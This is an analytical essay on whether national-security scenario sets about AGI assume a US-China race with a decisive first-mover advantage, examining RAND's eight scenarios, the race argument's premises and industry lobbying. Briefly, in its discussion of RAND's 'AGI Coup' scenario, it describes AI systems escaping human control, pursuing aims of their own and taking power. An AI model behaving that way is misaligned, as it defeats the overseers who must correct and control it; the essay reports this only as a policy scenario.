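# Race and first-mover assumptions in national-security scenarios of AGI

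## What AGI, security scenario sets and a "race" are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Since about 2023, institutes that advise governments on national security have written extensively about how AGI would affect the balance of power between states, especially the United States and China. Much of this work consists of scenarios, which are short, contrasting stories about the future. In many of these scenarios and related policy papers, the two countries are racing to build AGI, and the first to succeed will permanently dominate the other.

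Neither "AGI" nor "race" has a settled meaning, and people who disagree about the claim are sometimes just using the words differently.

### AGI and ASI

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) use a definition close to the one above in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a paper from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the US government on defence. They say in a note that researchers have offered several definitions, and that they are interested in how very capable AI would affect geopolitics, whatever it is called.

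The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets a lower bar for AGI. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines the term as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as an agent that pursues complex goals on its own over long periods and at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every domain. A system that drafted contracts, wrote software and planned experiments as well as an ordinary professional could meet the CNAS definition and fall well short of the other.

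Some definitions of AGI use economic results instead of capability. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, lists two: $100 billion in profits, which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly use as a threshold, and 10% world GDP growth, which comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. It also lists "transformative AI", a related term for AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. If AGI means 10% growth, it could arrive years after the system that eventually produces that growth.

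Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in every field. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, places AGI and ASI on one scale. On its fastest trajectory, many AGI systems run in parallel and speed up AI research until AI far surpasses human performance on most or all cognitive capabilities. Writers about the race tend to switch between the two terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to spread the idea of a race with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In three sentences quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he says that superintelligence gives the decisive advantage but that the race is to AGI. His argument needs the further premise that whoever reaches AGI first also reaches ASI first.

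*On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, describes AGI's threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable", and CNAS allows that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. If nobody can tell when a state has AGI, nobody can tell which state got there first. The choice of definition also affects what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended a US government response to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined the technology. Those who believed that AGI gives an advantage to whoever has it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal processes.

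Some would drop the term AGI. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an opinion piece that CNAS republished, welcomed the term's absence from the White House's AI Action Plan and dismissed it as an arbitrary label that might interest industry insiders.

### What a scenario set is

A scenario set is a group of contrasting stories about the future, built to widen planning rather than to predict. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, gives the fullest account of the method. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A planner facing a risk can collect more data and calculate better probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so more data will not settle the matter, and the planner does better to test a policy against several quite different futures. The office therefore does not estimate how likely each of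 its five stories is. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies in each story.

Authors usually start from factors that are both important and uncertain, and give each factor two plausible extremes. For example, combining the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) with the number of leading developers (one or many) gives four combinations, which differ enough that each needs its own scenario. Finer divisions produce more scenarios. Pavel and colleagues at RAND combined two patterns of development with four geopolitical outcomes to get eight.

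Each extra axis with two ends doubles the number of possible combinations. The Government Office for Science used five such axes for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, places five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, but says that it has not defined either dimension precisely and that the placement is approximate.

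The scenario sets for security readers come mostly from think tanks that work close to government. RAND began its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) worked directly with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. On 26 March 2025 the two brought about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry to Ottawa for a day. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the background material around three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably humans can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. From the possible combinations, they picked five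 scenarios for 2030 that would bring out neglected security risks, including one with a single controllable ASI and one with two or more.

CNAS takes the United States and China through four phases instead of using a grid: both are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, and both have it.

Government foresight offices write scenarios too, though often for a wider readership. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) contains vignettes about a school that sends parents a running measure of their child's fidgeting, a couple who draw up a contract with the wife's AI companion, and a tenant whom landlords' software keeps rejecting. These stories are not meant to explore rivalry between great powers. The same office lent staff to run two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, so the two kinds of work share people and methods.

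Nearly every set carries a notice that its stories are not predictions, partly out of caution and partly because of how authors choose the stories. Pavel and colleagues looked for the futures with the greatest impact rather than the most probable ones, reasoning that a small chance of an extreme outcome can still deserve a plan. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invite readers to set likelihood aside for the moment and ask, "What if they occurred?"

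So it would be unfair to criticise a scenario merely for being unlikely. But it is fair to question an assumption that all of a study's scenarios share, because comparing those scenarios cannot test it. Pavel and colleagues openly assume throughout that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and CNAS openly stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. The RAND team adds that its 26 interviewees, mainly AI experts, guided the selection of scenarios, and that any blind spots they had may have carried over.

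### Competition, arms race, race and first-mover advantage

People use "race" for at least four things that can occur separately.

Competition is the loosest of them. Rivals try to outdo each other, with no set end point. Economic growth is one example, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "there is no GDP race". One country may grow faster this year and another next year, both can get richer at once, and no level of output would make either the permanent winner.

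Rivals are in an arms race when each builds up military strength in reaction to the other. An arms race doesn't need an end point. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding to their nuclear arsenals for decades after both had the bomb, though neither could have said which addition would win the race. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that both sides can end up worse off in absolute terms, even if one gains power relative to the other.

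A race in the strict sense has an end state that someone can reach first. The space race gained one in 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the decade was out. Until then it had been closer to what Mateusz describes, two powers repeatedly trying to outdo each other to show whose programme was more advanced. Apollo 11 met Kennedy's goal in July 1969, and the Soviet Union never sent a crew. But the United States kept rather little from winning. By the time its last crew left the Moon in December 1972, it had gained prestige, rock samples and engineering experience, but no means of keeping anyone else off the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already ruled out claiming territory there.

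A first-mover advantage is whatever the first to arrive gains over the second *because* it was first. If a country with a larger economy and a stronger army reached AGI first, much of its power afterwards would be power it already had, not a first-mover advantage. A patent is a clear example of such an advantage. It gives the holder an exclusive right, usually for twenty years from filing, and a rival who independently makes the same invention a month later generally cannot sell it without a licence. A tiny lead in time becomes a large advantage, whose size and length the law has fixed beforehand. This can happen without a race, since the inventor may never have heard of the rival. No statute gives the first state to reach AGI such an advantage, so any it gained would have to come from the technology itself, from what the state did with it, and from how long others took to catch up.

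Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define "racing to AGI" by motive. A state races if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI faster than others. Such a state has reason to avoid rules that would slow its own developers and to slow its competitors' developers where it can. Under this definition, a government that spends heavily on AI for its hospitals and factories is competing but not racing. A government can also expect AGI and still decline to race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

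### A lead and a decisive strategic advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the finish line of an AGI race as the point at which one side gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to allow "complete world domination". They reason that without such an advantage, the winner could not dominate the losers, who might eventually catch up, so the contest would be a high-stakes competition rather than a race. The finish line is therefore the power that AGI is supposed to bring, rather than AGI itself. That power might come with AGI, with ASI, with some narrower system or not at all.

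A lead only means that one state has something another does not have yet. In one phase of the CNAS scenario, one country has AGI and the other doesn't. This is a lead by definition, and the scenario treats converting it into wealth, power and influence as a separate step. Even great superiority falls short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the side that was stronger by any measure failed to impose the political order it wanted. Iraq is the weakest of his cases, since the invasion did remove the government. He also describes valuable advantages that lie between a lead and a decisive advantage, such as being strong enough to win a major war with heavy losses, or to bargain from a better position without being able to dictate terms.

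Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" describes a capacity, so a state could have such an advantage and choose not to use it. Some people who argue for racing use other terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. Judging by the wording alone, this is a stretch for Amodei's phrase, because a country can be militarily superior to every rival without being close to ruling them.

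### The security dilemma

International-relations scholars also use the idea of a security dilemma to explain how rivals come to arm against each other. In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants war. A state strengthens its defences out of fear, its neighbour cannot be sure that the new forces are only for defence and strengthens its own, and this seems to confirm the first state's fear.

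The development of the atomic bomb followed something like this pattern. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and after Hiroshima Stalin gave the Soviet programme top priority. Mateusz concludes more generally that a move rivals merely perceive as hostile is likely to provoke a counter-move. AI is easy to misread in this way. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them can also find weaknesses in another country's, and an outside observer has little evidence of which use its owners intend.

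A security dilemma can feed an arms race that has no finish line. Whether the states in such a race can stop depends on what each stands to gain. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing to arm whatever the other does, or in a coordination game, where restraint is stable once each side expects it of the other.

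## The argument that states must race to AGI

People who want their government to race to AGI usually give one or two reasons and leave their other assumptions unstated. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, spelled out those assumptions. In their reconstruction, supporters of a race assume that AGI is technically feasible soon, that a state which controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or is likely to.

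Getting from there to "we should speed up" takes a bit more. The full argument has six premises:

1. AGI is feasible soon, and it has a recognisable finish line.
2. The first state to get there gains a decisive advantage over the others.
3. The advantage lasts.
4. A rival is racing, or soon will be.
5. Speeding up improves a state's chance of being first, at an acceptable risk.
6. States could not trust an agreement to hold back.

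This list leaves out the assumption about security and prosperity, which adds little to the argument when the states are rivals. If premise 2 is true, a hostile state could dominate everyone else, and most governments would readily see that as a threat. The assumption matters more between allies, because Britain could accept all six premises and still be content to let the United States win.

The list also separates gaining an advantage from keeping it, because a state can gain one and then lose it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

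Premises 5 and 6 come from other parts of the paper, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report two arguments that advocates of racing use to play down the risk. The first is that AGI that acted as its makers intended could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, in which case slowing AI development would also slow safety research. The advocates also see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from a binding agreement, so anyone who argues for racing has to explain why they can't make one.

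The conclusion depends on all six premises. If AGI brings no decisive advantage, a state can tolerate coming second, and if no rival is racing, it has no need to hurry. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the premises were independent, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26%.

The premises aren't independent, though. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do AI research and speed up their own improvement. That would bring powerful AI sooner, widen the leader's advantage and make it harder to catch up, so anyone who expects an explosion will find the first three premises likely together. A defender can also say that 26% is enough to justify racing when losing means subjugation. That reply works only if racing doesn't add comparable dangers, which is the subject of premise 5.

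None of the six premises mentions the United States, so a planner in Beijing who accepted them would have the same reason to race as a planner in Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate this self-interested argument from the moral argument that a country should race because the world would be much better off if it won. Only the moral argument gives one side a reason to race that the other lacks.

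### Where the argument came from

Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage in 2014, when he asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world. He thought this was more likely if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks than if it took decades. He favoured collaboration over racing, and warned that competition would tempt projects to skimp on safety.

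American officials began to worry about an AI race with China before many of them thought about AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates the worry to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The early arguments were about topics such as facial recognition and the Pentagon's AI budget. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, three ideas about AGI became popular in Washington: that it was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

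Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 combined all three. He argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of only months could be decisive, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. He expected the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. He foresaw a deal with China only once it was clear that the United States would win the race. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on its spread.

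In Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a coalition of democracies wins the race. The coalition would scale up AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became democracies. Those that refused would face a military with superior AI. If this went well, Amodei wrote, democracies might turn their lead into a durable advantage and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without a rival of comparable size. He presented this as an optimistic possibility, not a prediction.

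*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects many such statements and calls the view behind them the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, after which even a small gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. In their scenario, the leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, which Mitre and Predd call "wonder weapons". Finally, it stops all other AI programmes by threat or by force, making its position permanent.

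Amadori and colleagues contrast this with two other doctrines. People who hold the extinction doctrine agree that superintelligence would be that powerful but expect humans to lose control of it, so they reject premise 5. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of the work that humans now do without overturning the balance of power, so they reject premise 2.

### From essays to official statements

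The argument reached Congress as a formal proposal on 19 November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations is for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members, from both parties, voted for the report.

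Under the recommendation, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The recommendation sets no date and does not specify what the United States would do with AGI after acquiring it.

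Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. When the interviewer asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. His reply did not address whether either government could control it.

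Kuiken argued for haste on the grounds that Americans should assume they will be surprised by how advanced China is, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He has some historical support, because American analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb as early as 1949. But their successors overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. Anyone who assumes a surprise is acting without evidence for premise 4, and no evidence from China could count against the assumption.

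By 2025, American politicians of both parties talked about an AI race, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives several examples. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI, but he also warned that AI could bring new threats without safeguards. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

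The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed its goal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", aims for "global dominance" through the largest AI ecosystem. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". These officials want to win a race, but they reject premise 1, so one cannot count them as supporters of the race to AGI.

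Other statements from the same administration come closer to the argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who stated premise 5 when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would fit almost any version of the race (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

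### Who carried the argument to Washington

The Transformer article draws on research for *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They argue that companies and investors promoted the race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation.

According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. When the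 Trump administration asked for views on its AI plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the AI industry, calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

Anthropic asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. The Biden-era officials who feared losing a race to AGI had their own network of think tanks and funders. The article names CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and RAND, both of which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It also discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main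 funder.

Defenders can fairly answer that a self-interested advocate may still be right. The article itself acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises maximum acceleration but accepts that the competition and the risks are real. Some advocates also make a case for racing that does not depend on anyone gaining a decisive advantage. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies, argues that countries that fall behind in AI come to depend on foreign technology and become vulnerable to coercion. That could happen with ordinary AI, much as countries now depend on foreign gas.

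The evidence about lobbying therefore does not show whether the premises are true. It does weaken one common reason for accepting them, which is that many officials believe them. If those officials took the idea from the same few companies, essays and think tanks, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Is there a finish line?

The claim that AGI is feasible soon is defensible but uncertain. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that expected dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Heads of AI companies have predicted earlier dates, though they also raise money on the expectation that AGI will come soon.

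The assumption that the race has a clear finish line is harder to defend. The Intercept raised an early form of this objection in a 2019 piece about an AI race with China: "Beat them at what, exactly?" AGI has no finish line as clear as a nuclear test, in which the device either explodes or doesn't, and rivals can tell from outside. Within a week of the first Soviet test in 1949, an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from it.

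The second sentence of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation sets two different thresholds for AGI. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Congress could declare the project finished under the first threshold when the second might still be years away.

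Nobody has the authority to settle disputes over whether AGI has been reached. In 2023 the prominent AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay titled "Artificial general intelligence is already here". In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI was already clear. Meanwhile Krishnan, as a White House adviser, was dismissing AGI as a distraction. If the 2023 essay was right, American companies reached AGI first, but the United States did not gain the power to dominate China, so premise 2 is already false on that definition of AGI.

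A defender of the argument will reply that these systems are not what anyone meant by AGI, and that a system's capability matters, not what it is called. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize racing but accept this point, since they treat the goal of the race as a decisive advantage rather than AGI itself.

The reply avoids disputes over terminology, but if the finish line is whatever AI gives a decisive advantage, premise 2 becomes true by definition, and the open question is whether any such AI is possible. The reply also leaves planners without a specific target. The best candidate is probably AI that can automate AI research, since the dominance doctrine depends on it. A company might notice when its own systems reached that point, but a rival government would struggle to tell from outside. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this would be decisive, because they expect diminishing returns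 and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the advantage could depend on the size of a state's lead rather than on reaching any particular level of AI. On an imaginary scale, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a state could not stop after crossing a threshold. It would have to stay far enough ahead of a rival that is also advancing, and the race begins to look like an ordinary arms race.

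Officials also disagree about what winning the race means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which it likens more to securing oil than to building nuclear weapons. The goal affects whether a government should sell advanced chips to third countries. Sales risk leaking chips to China, a concern if the goal is military, but they are the way to win if the goal is the largest share of the world's AI market, as Sacks described it.

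Arbel and Tokson argue that technology alone could never end a military race to AGI. To win for good, a state would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and keep watch afterwards, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. The dominance doctrine includes almost the same step, in which the leader forcibly stops every other AI programme. Supporters and critics therefore largely agree that the race would end through a government's deliberate action against its rival. Vance warned that losing might mean enslavement, but neither his warning nor Trump's slogan describes what the United States would do to China if it won.

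## How the scenario sets write a race into their design

Scenario writers have to decide who wins the race, how, and what happens afterwards, all of which a politician's slogan can leave out. Scenario sets therefore show the assumptions of the race argument more plainly than speeches do. The eight scenarios that Pavel and colleagues published at RAND in July 2025 are the best place to start, because they explain how they built the set and which parts they doubt.

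Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AI and Geopolitics* that nations could see their power rise or fall depending on how they harness and manage AI. The title of the 2025 report repeats the idea. Power here means power relative to other nations, which is the measure used throughout the scenario set.

### How RAND built its eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues first searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". They found little theory, so they also read statements by people in the industry, independent journalists and technologists. They name Aschenbrenner's essay among the detailed scenarios already published. Some of their material therefore came from an industry with its own reasons to talk about a race.

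They then drafted several scenarios and tried them out in 26 confidential interviews of about an hour each with prominent commentators on AI, technology and geopolitics, including former policymakers. They revised the drafts after the interviews and more reading.

The approach draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers set out in 1993. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, works out which ones might fail, and picks signposts that would give early warning. Pavel and colleagues accordingly follow each story with a discussion of what would have to be true for it to happen, where they raise most of their doubts.

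The interviewees saw drafts that were quite different from the final scenarios. The team had sorted the drafts by whether governance won or lost, and it won in two of the five. In the New Renaissance, AGI development continued under strict controls and brought an age of scientific progress. In the Corked Bottle, people judged the risks too great and halted development. Governance lost in the other three: AI itself won, one country or alliance harnessed AGI and left everyone else "out in the AGI cold", or nonstate groups used AGI and caused anarchy. The interviewers asked which future was most likely and which was most preferable. Pavel and colleagues report the themes of the answers, but not how many people chose each future.

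For the final set, Pavel and colleagues replaced the question of governance with the questions of how many actors develop AGI and whose power it increases. The first came from their interviews, in which experts repeatedly said that the number of actors would do much to determine the outcome and that American policy could influence that number, for example through export controls on chips. In effect, the draft in which one country predominates became two scenarios, one where the United States predominates and one where China does. The New Renaissance has no counterpart in the final eight. Pavel and colleagues don't explain this omission specifically, saying only that they revised the drafts to capture high-impact futures that would interest policymakers.

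| Whose power rises | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.** Several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips. | **The New '90s.** American companies build AGI in partnership with Washington, and everyone else falls behind. |
| US adversaries | **Cold War 2.** The United States and China build roughly equal AGI and compete for influence. | **Authoritarian Advantage.** AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China spreads its influence while unrest weakens the United States. |
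| Neither | **The Wild Frontier.** AGI proves cheap and spreads to companies and nonstate groups that governments cannot control. | **The AGI Coup.** Companies rush out AGI systems, which escape human control and take power. |
| Nobody's, because development halts | **The Corked Bottle.** After an accident, states sign a treaty to limit AGI and then cheat on it. | **Mushroom Cloud Computing.** China fears falling behind for good and takes steps that could lead to war. |

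Two of the eight scenarios favour the United States only because the grid has one cell for that outcome under each heading, so the proportion does not imply a 25% chance of one.

### Where the race enters the grid

In the original grid, Pavel and colleagues label half the scenarios "Multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI" and the other half "One actor leads AGI development". Their written description of the same axis is broader. It runs from a single actor or small coalition to a wide spread of developers, and they point out that sharing research could lead to a formal coalition or to open collaboration among many. The labels omit these ways for several developers to work on AGI without racing. The grid also has no cell for governments that want AGI but do not much care who gets it first.

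That missing case is plausible. Pavel and colleagues suggest the internet as an analogy for the coalition scenario. The United States developed it and spread it first among its allies, and it later spread worldwide. The country benefited early and took a leading part in governing the internet without having to keep it from its rivals.

The labels also fit two of the stories badly. The Corked Bottle is in the racing half, though its central event is a treaty. The AGI Coup is in the half where one actor leads, yet it begins with several companies racing to build AGI and militaries rushing to use it, while cautious actors fall behind. It is also the set's strongest warning against racing, because haste leaves the companies without adequate safeguards.

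The outcome axis favours the race argument more than the labels do. Pavel and colleagues say that AGI "empowers" a state if it increases the state's relative national power from its pre-AGI level. Suppose AGI doubled incomes in both the United States and China without changing the military balance. Most people in both countries would call that a good result, but by this measure neither country would have gained on the other, and none of the four outcomes would describe it.

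Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, in proportion to each other. They cover it "to varying degrees" under the two outcomes where one side gains, rather than separately, because they think such gains often favour one side.

In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China invest heavily and try to deny each other AI research and resources, but both end up with roughly equivalent AGI. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI stays expensive, so only large companies and states can build it, and these two countries crowd out everyone else. The two have rough military and economic parity, and they argue over Taiwan and the South China Sea. They also try to lock other countries into using their systems, and deploy autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons that could start a war by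 miscalculation.

Parity here counts as a gain for America's adversaries, which is consistent with the definition because the United States begins with an edge and ends without one. But the danger in the scenario comes from the assumption that neither country feels it can allow the other a competitive advantage, so both build as fast as possible, and not from China's having AGI. Two countries with the same systems and less fear of each other might coexist safely. Pavel and colleagues leave some room for this when they suggest openness about AGI development and Track Two diplomacy (talks between experts outside government) as ways to lower the risk of war.

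The experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed were generally averse to treating the outcome as the United States "winning" or "losing", and expected a large transformation of society with heavily mixed results. In response, Pavel and colleagues included outcomes in which both sides lose power or development stops, but none in which both sides gain. They say that their set is not exhaustive.

The choice of measure is also defensible. A report about the rise and fall of nations has to cover which nations gain on others, and American officials, its main readers, are entitled to ask what AGI would do to American power. The problem arises when someone uses the scenarios to choose a policy. Pavel and colleagues conclude that investing in American leadership in AI research, development and talent is a foundational strategy "across multiple favorable scenarios". That strategy looks robust because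 they assumed American leadership when they wrote the favourable scenarios, which are those in which the United States gains relative power.

RAND's publications differ on this. In one from a year later, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy that is expressly not about winning.

### How the leader wins in two of the stories

The New '90s comes closest to the race argument, and its title recalls Amodei's "eternal 1991". American companies build AGI in unusually close partnership with the government. AI favours attackers because it is much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and decides against spreading the technology widely. Companies build huge data centres, and AGI speeds up research in materials science, biology and manufacturing. The economy grows rapidly, military capabilities improve with it,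 and Washington decides which other countries get access.

The United States wins partly because it is first, but its larger lead is in putting AGI to use. Other countries are "more than a year behind" in creating AGI and years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues offer several possible causes for the delay, without choosing among them: export controls keep China short of computing power, strict security prevents theft from American laboratories, or foreign developers fail to find a way around the shortage. If the controls leaked or someone found a method that needed less computing power, the gap in creating AGI might shrink to a few months.

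The story has other conditions too:

- The United States can lead in AI with much less help from other countries than in the coalition scenario.
- Researchers succeed in making AGI do what its operators intend.
- American institutions cope with the social disruption.
- Adversaries are too weak to challenge American leadership.

The New '90s assumes the last of these, which is nearly the conclusion of the race argument. It describes what a lasting lead might look like but gives no evidence about whether being first would produce one.

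Pavel and colleagues admit that the historical analogies for this scenario are weaker. They suggest the United States after the Second World War and the Cold War, and Britain during its early lead in the industrial revolution. Neither fits well. The United States stood alone in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had collapsed, not because it had kept a technology to itself. Britain used its industrial lead to project power around the world but never stopped Germany or the United States from industrialising.

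Pavel and colleagues place Authoritarian Advantage in the half of their scenarios where one actor leads AGI development, but they never say in the story that China reaches AGI first. China leads in selling AGI widely and integrating it into society. It wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. At home, robots replace low-skilled workers, and automated surveillance lets the government identify dissidents with almost perfect accuracy.

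Meanwhile, the United States has high unemployment, disinformation and civil unrest. It brings manufacturing home to avoid depending on China, but this raises costs and slows growth. It also quarrels with allies whose economies are tied to China's.

China wins in this scenario because AGI suits its form of government. Autocrats have trouble getting honest advice, since subordinates tell them what they want to hear, and Pavel and colleagues suppose that AGI could solve this "dictator's dilemma" by being "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". In democracies, privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultations slow the adoption of AGI. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that Western intellectuals once had similar fears about Soviet central planning, which had proved unfounded by 1991, but they think AGI might fix weaknesses of autocracy that could not be fixed then.

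The assumption that AGI advisers would be loyal is doubtful. Pavel and colleagues undermine it in their AGI Coup scenario, where people trust AGI systems with more and more decisions and the systems turn out to have aims of their own. A ruler who relied on AGI for an honest account of his country could do little to check whether the account was honest.

If Authoritarian Advantage were the real danger, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose, because its troubles in the scenario come from job losses, distrust and costly trade policy. An American official who took the scenario seriously would probably spend money on helping workers and keeping allies, and might even prefer slower AI development to give society more time to adapt.

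The leader wins for different reasons in the two scenarios, and a head start matters much only in The New '90s. Pavel and colleagues are uncertain even about that. In their discussion of the coalition scenario, they say it is not clear that technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, because a fast follower might arrive soon enough to realise the benefits. They also say that a follower without enough computing power might never catch up. None of the eight scenarios explores a successful fast follower.

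### Five questions for other scenario sets

The same questions are useful for any set of AI scenarios:

1. Is there a finish line?
2. Does the first to cross it get a decisive prize?
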